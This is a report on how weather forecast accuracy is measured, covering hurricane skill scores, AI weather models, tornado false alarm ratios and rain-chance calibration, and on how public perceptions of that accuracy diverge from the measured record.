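# Why public judgments of AI reliability diverge from measured accuracy

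## How weather forecasts are scored and how much they have improved

People rely on doctors, news outlets, weather services and now artificial intelligence (AI) systems without being able to fully check their work. People's impressions of how often a source is right can differ a good deal from its scored record. Weather forecasting is the oldest field in which researchers can measure that difference well. A forecast names a place and a time, so anyone can later compare it with the actual weather. Weather services have made these comparisons for decades and publish the results. For example, the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) page has downloadable data on the errors of individual official US hurricane forecasts going back to 1970.

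People still joke about weather forecasters being wrong, but surveys contradict the idea that the public generally distrusts them. Why might people misjudge forecasters when their record is public?

An answer has to distinguish measured accuracy, perceived accuracy, trust and reliance. Measured accuracy is how often, or how closely, a source's outputs match what turned out to be true on a stated set of cases. Perceived accuracy is how often people believe the source is right, as they report it in a survey or experiment. Trust is a willingness to depend on the source. Reliance is what people do, such as boarding up a house because of a hurricane forecast or accepting an AI system's answer without looking it up. A person's perception of accuracy, trust and reliance may not match. A farmer may think the local forecast is right nine days in ten and still refuse to cut hay based on it, because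 one wrong forecast would ruin the crop. A family on the coast may think poorly of forecasters and evacuate anyway because the sheriff ordered it.

People can underestimate or overestimate a system's accuracy. Someone who underrates hurricane forecasts may stay in a house that is about to flood, while someone who overrates rain forecasts may use one to set the date of an outdoor wedding two weeks away, even though forecasts that far ahead are of little use. "Reliability" here has its everyday meaning of how dependably a system gives right and safe results. Meteorologists also use the word in a narrower technical sense, which this report calls calibration.

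### Error, skill and calibration

Meteorologists use "verification" to mean assessing a forecast's quality by comparing it with what happened, according to CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian reference site. Every six hours during a tropical cyclone (a hurricane, typhoon or weaker storm of the same kind), forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) predict the position of the storm's centre and the strength of its winds at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, they reconstruct each storm's path and strength from the observations and score every forecast against this reconstruction, called the best track.

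*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the center's review of the 2025 season, distinguishes error from skill. Track error is the distance over the Earth's surface between a storm centre's forecast position and its best-track position at the same moment. Intensity error is the absolute difference between forecast and actual maximum wind speed. Both measures are easy to understand, but some storms are harder to forecast than others, so larger errors in a given year may only reflect more difficult storms.

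Skill corrects for this by comparing the forecast with a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If the baseline misses by 100 miles and the forecast misses by 28, skill is 100 × (100 − 28) / 100, or 72%. A perfect forecast scores 100%, one that matches the baseline scores zero, and one that does worse than the baseline scores below zero.

For storm tracks the baseline is a statistical model, CLIPER5. It combines the storm's current motion with what past storms have tended to do, and it contains no information about the current state of the atmosphere. Any forecast that cannot improve on it has added nothing. In the 2025 Atlantic season CLIPER5 missed by 190.6 nautical miles on average at 48 hours, and the official forecast missed by 53.4, which gives the same 72% as the made-up example. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres.)

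The 2025 forecasts of storm strength show why errors alone can be misleading. At 120 hours, the official intensity error was 20.4 knots, 50% higher than the previous five-year average of 13.6. But the error of the intensity baseline rose by about 90%, because so many of the year's storms strengthened abruptly. Skill therefore increased from 32% to 46%.

Skill scores also have limits because their baseline, CLIPER5, only partly tracks how difficult a season is to forecast. The NHC found that from 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5's error accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues consider the baseline a suitable, if imperfect, measure of difficulty for a whole season and probably a less useful one for a single storm.

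Probability forecasts are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. One day is not enough to check calibration. A dry afternoon after a 70% forecast of rain does not show that the forecast was wrong, since about three in ten such afternoons should be dry. Calibration also differs from skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gave a 30% chance every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would be useless for telling which days were more likely to be wet.

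The NHC publishes odds of this kind for storm formation, giving each area of disturbed weather a probability, in steps of ten percentage points, of becoming a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. It made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day odds were generally well calibrated, although storms formed slightly more often than forecast when the stated chance was 70 to 90%. The seven-day odds were too low when the stated chance was 10 to 30%.

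The cone on hurricane maps also depends on past frequencies. The NHC draws a circle around each forecast position, sized so that two-thirds of its official errors over the previous five years would fall inside. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle at 48 hours has a radius of 62 nautical miles. If future errors resemble past ones, the centre of the storm will lie outside its circle about one time in three. A viewer who takes the cone for a boundary will count each of those cases as a failed forecast, even though they are expected when the cone is drawn correctly.

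### The hurricane record

Track forecasts for the 2025 Atlantic season were better than the average of the previous five years at every lead time. Mean error rose from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours.

| Hours ahead | Official track error (nautical miles) | Baseline error (nautical miles) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.1 | 41.5 | 52% |
| 24 | 32.6 | 89.2 | 64% |
| 48 | 53.4 | 190.6 | 72% |
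| 72 | 85.2 | 293.6 | 71% |
| 96 | 110.5 | 381.4 | 71% |
| 120 | 162.0 | 438.5 | 63% |

Cangialosi and colleagues estimate that Atlantic track errors fell by about 75% over "the past couple of decades" for forecasts 24 to 72 hours ahead, and by 60 to 70% over 20 years for forecasts 96 and 120 hours ahead. The 75% decline probably took longer than two decades. To end at 53.4 nautical miles, the error must have started above 210, which is worse than the no-skill baseline's error in 2025, and professional forecasters are unlikely to have done that badly in 2005. In the same review, a decline of 60 to 70% for the eastern North Pacific is measured from 1990, and the Atlantic figure may well be too. The improvement is very large over either period.

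The five-year average of track error in the Pacific has recently levelled off. Forecasts there still set accuracy records in 2025 at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours, though that season's storms were somewhat easier than usual to forecast.

Intensity has been harder to forecast, and Atlantic intensity errors have fallen only modestly in a couple of decades, with large swings between years. The main difficulty is rapid intensification, a rise in a storm's maximum winds of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, and they made up about 10% of all forecasts, a high share.

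The same hurricane season can look good or bad depending on which measure a reader sees, and missed targets are easier to put in a headline than high skill scores. The National Hurricane Center reports its 48-hour Atlantic forecast errors under a federal performance law. In 2025, its track error was 53.4 nautical miles, narrowly missing the target of 52, and its intensity error was 13.7 knots, well above the target of 10. Yet its skill in forecasting both track and intensity was near its all-time high.

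Forecast errors also vary widely from storm to storm, which averages don't show. The mean track error is larger than the median at every lead time because a few storms, such as Philippe in 2023, have very large errors that pull it up. In 2025 the forecasters did well on strong storms such as Erin, Humberto and Melissa and much worse on Imelda and Fernand. Someone who lived through only one of these storms would have seen an unrepresentative sample of the forecasters' record.

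### Lead time at the European centre

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs one of the world's leading global forecast models, measures progress differently, by how many days ahead a forecast stays useful. Its staff look at the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, because the pattern of that height over a continent shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather below. They correlate the forecast departures from the seasonal normal with the actual ones and note the lead time at which the correlation drops below 80%.

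Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet estimated in a 2015 *Nature* review that weather forecasts had gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as good as a five-day forecast in 2005.

Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that the lead-time curve, which starts in 1981, has stayed high but shows no clear recent rise. They attribute this to natural variation between years and to the single best-estimate forecast improving less than the ensemble. An ensemble is a set of about 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, and its spread shows how uncertain the outlook is.

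Other scores did improve. The error of the six-day forecast reached its lowest value yet in both hemispheres. ECMWF also compares its current model with forecasts from ERA5, an older, frozen version of its system. Like the hurricane baseline, this comparison accounts for easy years, because they help the frozen system as well. By this measure, an upgrade in November 2024 improved upper-air ensemble scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011, according to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*.

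### AI weather models

Conventional models start from the present state of the atmosphere and solve the equations of physics to predict how it will change, which takes a supercomputer. AI weather models start from the same state but use relationships learned from decades of past weather data, and they run much faster. ECMWF put its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into regular service in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July.

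AIFS soon did better than the centre's physics model on most measures. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* puts its errors 5 to 15% lower for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain, AIFS gains up to one day of lead time. Haiden and colleagues found that AI models led the physics model by about a third of a day in forecasting large-scale patterns in the upper atmosphere, similar to the lead ECMWF's physics model has over other weather centres. The 5 to 15% range is for the first version of AIFS, and ECMWF replaced the ensemble version on 12 May 2026.

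Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, found that the AI model AIFS was 10 to 15% better than the physics model overall but worse at forecasting temperature in mountainous areas. AIFS uses a 31-kilometre grid and the physics model a 9-kilometre one. AI models' lead also tends to shrink over time unless their developers retrain them on more recent data.

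AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better than the physics model does, but it makes the storms too weak. Its grid is too coarse for the small, violent core of a hurricane, and its training smooths out the strongest winds. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, found that the shortfall averaged almost 29 knots for storms in 2025. They trained a second, smaller system to predict and correct AIFS's usual errors. This cut the average shortfall to about 2 knots and the typical error to a third of its previous size. In rapidly intensifying storms, the error fell from around 70 knots to about 23. The correction was still a prototype in August 2026, and its first version works only on the single AIFS forecast.

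Google DeepMind trained one model both on global weather data and on a database of nearly 5,000 past tropical cyclones, so that it learned about storm strength directly. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) tested this model on storms from 2023 to 2025. Five days ahead, its average track error was 230 kilometres, against 370 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The physics ensemble reaches 230 kilometres of error at about 3.75 days, so the AI model gives just over 30 hours more warning at equal accuracy. Its three-day intensity forecast was also 3.75 knots closer than that of a specialized US hurricane model, a gain equal to about ten years of earlier progress. Training on cyclone data seems to matter a great deal here. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, an October 2026 test on 2025 storms, found that FGN, a DeepMind global model, placed storms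 better than ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of 41 cases but underestimated their winds.

The NHC's 2025 scores allow a comparison with human forecasters, who by then were using the DeepMind model as one of their aids. The figures below are average track errors in nautical miles. The official Atlantic errors differ slightly from those in the earlier table because this comparison includes only forecasts for which every model was available, which excludes the season's first two storms.

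| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe the DeepMind model as slightly better than the official Atlantic forecast out to 72 hours, but the difference at 72 hours is 18%, which is more than slight. In the Atlantic, the human forecasters were a little closer at 120 hours, and the two were roughly level on intensity. The samples at the longest range are small, with 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, and many of these forecasts concern the same storm because they are issued every six hours.

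In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett urges readers to focus on the center's official forecast, which he says surpasses any individual model. That was a fair summary of earlier years, but for track in 2025 it was no longer true at most lead times, although the official forecast is still more consistent from one issue to the next. A reader who took the statement at face value would have underrated the AI model.

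*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the Miami station Local 10, covers the 2026 season up to 6 September in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones, while the two were level on intensity. For Hurricane Isaias in October, conventional models at first predicted a track toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted one toward the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day late. DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead.

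The 2026 Atlantic season had 10 named storms, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and Isaias was the only hurricane, so the year's Atlantic scores come from a small and odd sample. The reports of DeepMind's success are also not fully independent of one another, because some of the people who evaluated the forecasts co-wrote the DeepMind paper. They include John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who wrote the NHC's 2025 review, Wallace Hogsett, whose company analysed Isaias, and James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief who compiled the 2026 figures. This overlap is less worrying than it would be in most fields, because a storm's landfall is not a matter of opinion, the scoring rules predate the model, and the NHC's error records are public.

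### Where forecasts have improved least

Most of the celebrated progress has been in forecasting the large-scale flow of the atmosphere and the paths of storms. Forecasts of what people notice, such as whether it rains on them, how cold the morning is and how hard the wind blows, have improved more slowly.

Haiden reports that ECMWF's five-day error for temperature at the 850-hectopascal level, roughly 1.5 kilometres up, has fallen by 40% since 1985. The error two metres above the ground, where people live, has fallen by 25% over 30 years. Because the periods differ, the yearly rates are closer than these totals suggest, at roughly 1.2% aloft and 1% at the surface. Haiden and colleagues find that forecasts of other variables have also improved more aloft than at the surface. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between what models predict and what instruments measure. A model predicts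 for a grid cell several kilometres across, while a thermometer or rain gauge records one spot, and the difference counts as forecast error even when the model's value for the cell is correct.

A forecast can correctly predict scattered showers over a county and still seem wrong to someone whose garden stays dry.

An accurate forecast of the upper air also does not guarantee an accurate forecast at the surface. In short-range forecasts for Siberia, errors in the temperature aloft are almost unrelated to errors at ground level, because very cold air settles near the ground and its temperature changes independently of the air above. In ten-day forecasts for the US Midwest, errors aloft account for almost 60% of the variation in surface errors. Typical errors in five-day forecasts in 2025 were accordingly larger in Siberia, at about 4.7 degrees Celsius, than in the Midwest, at about 2.7 degrees.

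Rain forecasts have improved even more slowly. The November 2024 upgrade cut the number of large errors in surface temperature and wind by about 10%, but improved rain forecasts by only 0.5 to 1%. According to ECMWF's advisory committee, as reported in Haiden and Chevallier, skill at forecasting heavy summer rain over Europe had barely improved for some time and has only begun to do so.

However, really bad forecasts have become less common. ECMWF counts a surface temperature forecast as a large error if its score, which compares the whole range of the ensemble with the temperature that occurred, exceeds 5 degrees. The share of forecasts with such errors has fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. Large errors are about twice as common in winter as in summer. If people judge forecasters mainly by their blunders, the drop in large errors is the improvement they would be most likely to notice.

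Forecasts of hurricane strength have lagged behind forecasts of track. A resident who is told to expect a modest hurricane and gets a major one has experienced a serious failure, even if the track forecast was accurate. In June 2025, for example, NHC forecasters underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it struck southern Mexico. NHC track forecasts, however, are more accurate than average when US coastal watches and warnings are in effect, probably because reconnaissance aircraft are then collecting extra data. Americans on a threatened coast therefore tend to see better track forecasts than usual.

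Error scores also don't measure how steady a forecast is from one update to the next, which people following a storm notice. A forecast that swings from one landfall to another every six hours is hard to act on, even if its average error is small. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest track errors, but at first its forecasts jumped around erratically, while the official forecast moved gradually east. NHC forecasters accept some loss of accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. AI models are not always less steady, however, and Haiden found AIFS about 20% steadier than the physics model for temperature aloft.

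Public opinion may lag because people judge forecasts by local rain and surface temperature. This is a reasonable inference, but none of the verification studies surveyed the public. If it is correct, people should rate forecasts of some weather variables higher than others.

### The wet bias

The forecasts that reach the public are sometimes less accurate than they could be. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked the American broadcaster's stated chances of rain at 42 places over 14 months. In forecasts for the next few days, chances between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but those below 30% and above 90% were not. Overall, the forecasts overpredicted rain, significantly so from April to September. This is called a "wet bias", meaning that when a forecaster gives a small chance of rain, it rains less often than stated.

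Bickel, Floehr and Kim report in *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that the first sample contained about 169,000 forecasts from 2004 to 2006. They attribute the pattern of results to the channel's forecasting policies and tools, and note that it artificially avoided giving a 50% chance. A plausible motive for overstating the chance of rain is that unexpected rain annoys viewers more than unexpected dry weather. Viewers whose picnic is rained on after a 5% forecast are angry, while those who stay dry after a 20% forecast are relieved and seldom write in.

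The policy may lead viewers to misjudge the science behind the forecast without realizing it. Suppose the true chance of rain is 5% and the broadcaster says 20%. It will rain on only about five of a hundred such days, and a viewer who keeps a rough count will learn that the broadcaster overstates the chance of rain. The viewer would be right about the broadcast but wrong to blame the science.

Later data are mixed. The journal version of Bickel, Floehr and Kim's comparison (2011) covers almost 13 million rain forecasts made from November 2008 to October 2010 by the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. One regional table from that project, *TWC West*, covers The Weather Channel's 193,845 forecasts for California and Nevada. Its eleven columns fit stated chances from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, and on that reading rain fell on 11% of the occasions with a stated 10%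 chance, 16% of those with 20%, and 34% of those with 30%. That is a slight wet bias at 20% and none at 10% or 30%. California and Nevada are dry for much of the year, so they don't represent the whole country, least of all the East with its scattered summer thunderstorms. The figures are also 16 years old and predate AI weather models, so they are weak evidence either way about the rain chances a phone app shows today.

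## Surveys of what people believe about weather forecasts and warnings

### Satisfaction and confidence

Lazo, Morss and Demuth (2009), of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, found that Americans were generally satisfied with weather forecasts, despite the jokes about forecasters. They ran their survey online in November 2006. A sampling company e-mailed each person an individual, single-use link, which kept out weather enthusiasts who might otherwise have sought out the survey. The 1,520 people who completed it came from every state and resembled the population in sex and race, but were slightly older and better educated than average. The sample had too few very rich and very poor people and nobody without internet access.

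Almost 75% of forecast users said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the forecasts they received, and 8% said they were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. The researchers did not ask the 3.6% of respondents who never used forecasts, some of whom may avoid them out of distrust. Even if all of these respondents were dissatisfied, about 72% of the whole sample would still be satisfied.

Satisfaction is different from perceived accuracy, because people can be satisfied with a forecast that is often wrong if nothing better exists. Confidence is a closer measure of perceived accuracy. About 85% of respondents had high or very high confidence in forecasts for less than a day ahead, while 78% had low or very low confidence in forecasts for 7 to 14 days ahead. Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look, so confidence falls as accuracy does. Lazo and colleagues think people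 learned this from experience. By a conservative count, the average respondent saw or heard a forecast 115 times a month.

Respondents were also more confident in temperature forecasts than in forecasts of the chance of rain, and least confident in forecasts of the amount of rain. This fits the verification record, in which rain forecasts have improved more slowly than temperature forecasts. Yet when respondents rated the importance of 14 kinds of forecast information, the time and place of rain were among the highest rated, while cloud cover and wind direction were the lowest. Having less confidence in the information they care about most may be why people complain about forecasts but still check them every day.

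*Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Morss et al., 2008) used the same survey to study how people understand uncertainty. When a forecast gave a single temperature, most respondents expected the actual temperature to fall within a range around it. Someone who hears "75 degrees" and expects something in the seventies will not count 73 as a mistake.

Respondents also said they valued the service highly. Lazo and colleagues told each of them that their household was paying a certain amount in taxes for the National Weather Service, chosen at random from 11 amounts between $2 and $240 a year, and asked whether the service was worth it. More than half still said yes at $240, so the researchers extrapolated and estimated that half would say no at $286. The figure is rough because the question was hypothetical and the answers had no consequences for respondents, but people who thought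 forecasts worthless would be unlikely to answer this way.

In 2006, 90% of survey respondents rarely or never got a forecast from a phone or other portable device. Weather apps have since become a common source, and they often give very detailed forecasts far ahead with little warning about the uncertainty. *That's Not What My App Says* (2024), a survey of app users, found that people make some allowance for this, with low to moderate confidence on average in forecasts more than ten days ahead. People who thought their app was accurate and consistent also tended to trust it more.

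### Perceived accuracy over time in Hong Kong

A single survey cannot show whether public opinion has kept up with improvements in forecasts. Lazo and colleagues wrote that one-time ratings are hard to interpret and that repeating the same question over the years would be more useful. The Hong Kong Observatory, the city's weather service, has hired independent companies to do this regularly since 1989. Each telephone survey asks roughly 1,000 residents aged 15 or over what share of the Observatory's forecasts they consider accurate.

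The answers have barely changed in more than 30 years. The Hong Kong Observatory's *Poll results show accuracy of weather forecasts improving* (1998) gives an average of about 73% for the early 1990s and about 75% for 1998. In results the Observatory published in 2012, the average was 79.6%, the highest since 2006. The Observatory reports 77% for both 2024 and 2025. With 1,000 interviews, the sampling error of each average is probably about one percentage point, so the small rise from 73% to 77% is likely to be real. Britain's Met Office has found a similar level of approval, with about 78% of people rating physics-based forecasts accurate.

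Forecasts improved greatly over the same decades. When interviewers in Hong Kong asked about this directly in 1998, 72% of respondents said forecasts were more accurate than three or four years earlier, a share that had been stable for ten years. If most people saw an improvement every few years, their estimate of accuracy should have risen by more than the two points it did in the 1990s. They may have raised their standards as forecasts improved, so that a forecast that impressed them in 1990 seemed only adequate in 1998. Or they may have assumed that forecasts had improved because technology does, without comparing any.

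After the Observatory revised its rainstorm warning system in March 1998, the public's estimate of how often those warnings were accurate rose from 72% in one survey to 80% in the next.

The public's estimate is 13 or 14 points lower than the Observatory's own score, which was 91% in 2024 and 90% in 2025. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the people of Hong Kong underrate their forecasts, because a difference in standards alone could produce it. The Observatory applies a fixed rule to decide whether a forecast was accurate, while residents use their own standards. A resident who got wet on the way to work may count as wrong a forecast that passed the official test.

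### The errors people mind most

Public estimates of accuracy also depend on which errors people consider serious. Sauter and Wapler (2026), in *Which forecast errors matter most?*, tested this at two open days of the German Meteorological Service, in Offenbach in September 2024 and in Hamburg in June 2025. Posters described a planned leisure activity, the weather forecast and the actual weather. Visitors graded each forecast on the German school scale, from 1 for excellent to 6 for insufficient.

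Each of the eight stories contained one forecast error, in the place, timing, intensity or persistence of rain or a thunderstorm. For each kind of error, one story had people cancel their plans because of a forecast that proved too gloomy, and the other had them keep or adjust their plans and meet worse weather than forecast. The table gives the average grades, with higher grades being worse.

| Error in the forecast | Plans cancelled, weather better than forecast | Plans kept or adjusted, weather worse than forecast |
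|---|---|---|
| Place | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| Timing | 3.19 | 3.28 |
| Intensity | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| Persistence | 3.46 | 4.35 |
| Average | 3.36 | 3.85 |

In all four pairs, visitors graded the forecast more harshly when the weather was worse than forecast, by half a grade on average. The worst grade went to a forecast of intermittent rain when the rain was continuous, for which the most common vote was 6. These results fit the likely motive for the wet bias, which is to spare viewers unexpected rain.

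The size of the gap seems to depend on the consequences of the error as well as the error itself. The gap was smallest for timing, and in the timing story where bad weather came early, the people got back to their car in time. Visitors may have judged the forecasts partly by how badly the day went.

The 1,424 votes came from people who chose to visit a weather service, and Sauter and Wapler collected no information about them. Visitors could vote on as many stories as they liked. The most popular story drew 217 votes in Offenbach and 93 in Hamburg, so at least about 310 people took part if nobody voted twice on the same story. Everyone saw the stories in the same order, which may have affected the grades. Four stories appeared at both events, and their average grades differed by 0.01 to 0.34 between the two cities, so the results are fairly repeatable among such visitors.

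### Tornado warnings and the false alarm ratio

Researchers can compare people's beliefs with measured accuracy more closely for tornado warnings. In the United States, the National Weather Service issues all of them, and its records show how many in each county were followed by a tornado.

A tornado warning tells people in a particular area to take shelter at once, and it applies for a particular period. The agency counts the warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in that area during that period. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms. Nationally, it was 76% in 2003 and 74% over the five years to January 2014, according to Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*.

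Today's false alarm ratio for tornado warnings is probably somewhat lower. Forecasters have put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms since 2012, but they now also detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give less advance warning, according to research cited in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). In 2025, the US Commerce Department Office of Inspector General evaluated the warnings with a team from the research institute IDA. They found that the National Weather Service had met its false alarm target in nine of 12 years but had consistently missed its targets for the share of tornadoes detected and for warning time.

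Good forecasters can have a high false alarm ratio. Suppose they issue a warning whenever they think the chance of a tornado is one in four, because an unwarned tornado is far more dangerous than an unnecessary trip to the basement. If their estimates are perfectly calibrated, about three in four of their warnings will be false alarms.

The surveys suggest that most people don't notice how often weather warnings are wrong. Many forecasters fear that the public will stop listening after so many false alarms, but this could happen through people's beliefs only if they noticed the errors.

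Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone, each within a month of one of 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010. They asked how frequent false alarms were in the respondent's area, on a scale from 1 for "never" to 10 for "very frequent". Almost 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the county's official ratio did not predict people's answers, but people who trusted their local weather providers more thought false alarms were rarer.

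Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in July and August 2016, using four online questionnaires. Two of the questionnaires asked people how often they thought tornado false alarms happened where they lived. The average answer was 39 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used zip codes to match respondents with their counties' warning records for the previous five years. The average county false alarm ratio was 87%. Respondents' estimates had almost no correlation with their counties' ratios (0.01). Respondents in the same two surveys rated the accuracy of the tornado alerts they had received in the past year at 64 out of 100 on average.

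Lim and colleagues conclude that residents think warnings are more accurate than they are. This is probably right, but the gap between 39 and 87 overstates the error, because the survey asked how frequent false alarms are, not what share of warnings are false. The average respondent's county had about 12.6 tornado warnings in five years, or two and a half a year. A resident who remembers two false alarms a year may reasonably call that infrequent, even if every warning was false.

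The answers also suggest that people were not thinking in terms of a ratio. If they had been, those who gave a high number for false alarms would have given a low number for accuracy, but the two were almost unrelated. Many respondents may have been guessing, since the answers bunched at the low, middle and high points of the scale.

The lack of any link with the county record is also less surprising because false alarm ratios differ little between counties. About 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm. In a county with 12 warnings, a single tornado brings the ratio down from 100% to 92%, and even a resident who kept careful notes could not learn much from a difference that small. The National Weather Service doesn't announce when a warning was a false alarm or actively tell the public the average ratio. People get nearly four everyday forecasts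 a day and can check most of them by looking out of the window, which may be why their confidence in everyday forecasts follows accuracy better.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, compared survey answers with the National Weather Service's archives of warnings and tornadoes. They found that people's perceptions of accuracy depended partly on the local record and partly on their knowledge and demographic characteristics. Their 2013 conference abstract of the same title describes an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions in September 2012. The study covered missed tornadoes as well as false alarms. A missed tornado is far more striking than a quiet evening after a warning, so people may register misses where they overlook false alarms, which could explain why this study found a link with the record and the other two did not.

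### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Four studies give different answers to this question.

Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. On this account, errors reduce perceived accuracy, which reduces trust, which reduces reliance.

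Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done during the recent event. Respondents' behaviour did not depend on how frequent they thought false alarms were, but it did depend on their county's official false alarm ratio. When that ratio was ten points higher, the odds of taking some protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

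Lim and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Neither the county ratio nor the number of warnings the county had received predicted whether people reported taking protective action. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 8% higher for every ten points on the scale. People who thought alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted, with odds 15 to 18% higher for every ten points.

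Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analyzed records of tornado casualties across the United States between 1986 and 2004 rather than surveying people. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the local false alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths, after controlling for factors including the tornado's intensity and the length of the advance warning.

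The studies are easier to reconcile if false alarms can change what people do without changing what they say about false alarms. A person may hear the siren several times, see nothing happen, and gradually stop going to the basement without ever forming a view on how often warnings are wrong. Some of Lim and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their study, 868 people said they had not acted on a warning because they had learned from previous experience that they were not in danger, while only 459 said they did not believe the alert was accurate. Another 443 said that nobody else was taking action, so a habit of ignoring warnings could spread even to people who have had few false alarms themselves.

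This would explain why Trainor and colleagues found an effect of the official ratio but not of the perceived one, and it would also fit Simmons and Sutter's results on deaths. It does not explain why Lim and colleagues found no effect of the official ratio in their surveys, but the differences between counties there were small, which makes an effect hard to detect.

The surprising finding is that people who perceive more false alarms are more likely to act. This may be because taking protective action makes people notice false alarms. Someone who spent an hour sheltering in a closet is more likely to remember that no tornado came than someone who stayed on the sofa.

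The evidence for a false alarm effect has weaknesses too. Trainor and colleagues' 804 respondents came from only 17 events, so the county ratio had at most 17 values, and anything else that differed between those places could produce the same pattern. The events ranged from two false alarms, in Tulsa and Denver, to violent tornadoes in Kansas and Oklahoma. The researchers' model did not include storm strength, although people are presumably more likely to shelter during a violent tornado than during a false alarm. They call for "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

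The death counts Simmons and Sutter used are more reliable than people's recollections, but they do not show directly what people did. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the people in a tornado's path take shelter, and that sheltering reduces the risk of death by 80%. For expected deaths to rise by 12%, the share who shelter would have to fall to about 52%. For a rise of 29%, it would have to fall to about 41%. The smaller drop could easily go unnoticed in a survey, but the larger one should be visible, so its absence from Lim and colleagues' data is a reason to doubt the upper end of the range.

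False alarms probably make some people less likely to take shelter, but the effect is uncertain in size and doesn't seem to require that people know the false alarm ratio. If forecasters reduce false alarms by issuing fewer warnings, they miss more tornadoes. Partly for this reason, Ripberger and colleagues studied missed events alongside false alarms. The German visitors judged forecasts more harshly when bad weather surprised them.

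### Correct forecasts that look wrong

Some of the errors people blame on forecasters come from misreading the forecast. Sauter and Wapler note that people sometimes take a "30% chance of rain" to mean that rain will fall over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time, when it means that rain follows 30% of such forecasts. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues documented these misreadings in 2005 by questioning pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. A majority chose the correct meaning only in New York. In the European cities, the most common reading was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

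People who think a 30% chance of rain means it will rain for 30% of the day will often think the forecast has failed. They expect about seven hours of rain, but even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, seven out of ten such days will be completely dry. A half-hour shower will also look like a mistake to them. People who think the percentage refers to the area will expect some rain nearby every time, and will be wrong whenever the whole region stays dry.

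People who understand the percentage can still misjudge the forecast if they round it to a yes or a no. Someone who treats a 30% chance of rain as "no rain" will see rain three times in ten and will blame the forecaster each time, even though the forecaster predicted rain that often. The more often forecasts are near 50%, the worse this person's impression of the forecaster will be.

In *That's Not What My App Says*, a majority of participants correctly interpreted both of the rain chances they were shown, but some thought the number described how hard, how much or how long it would rain.

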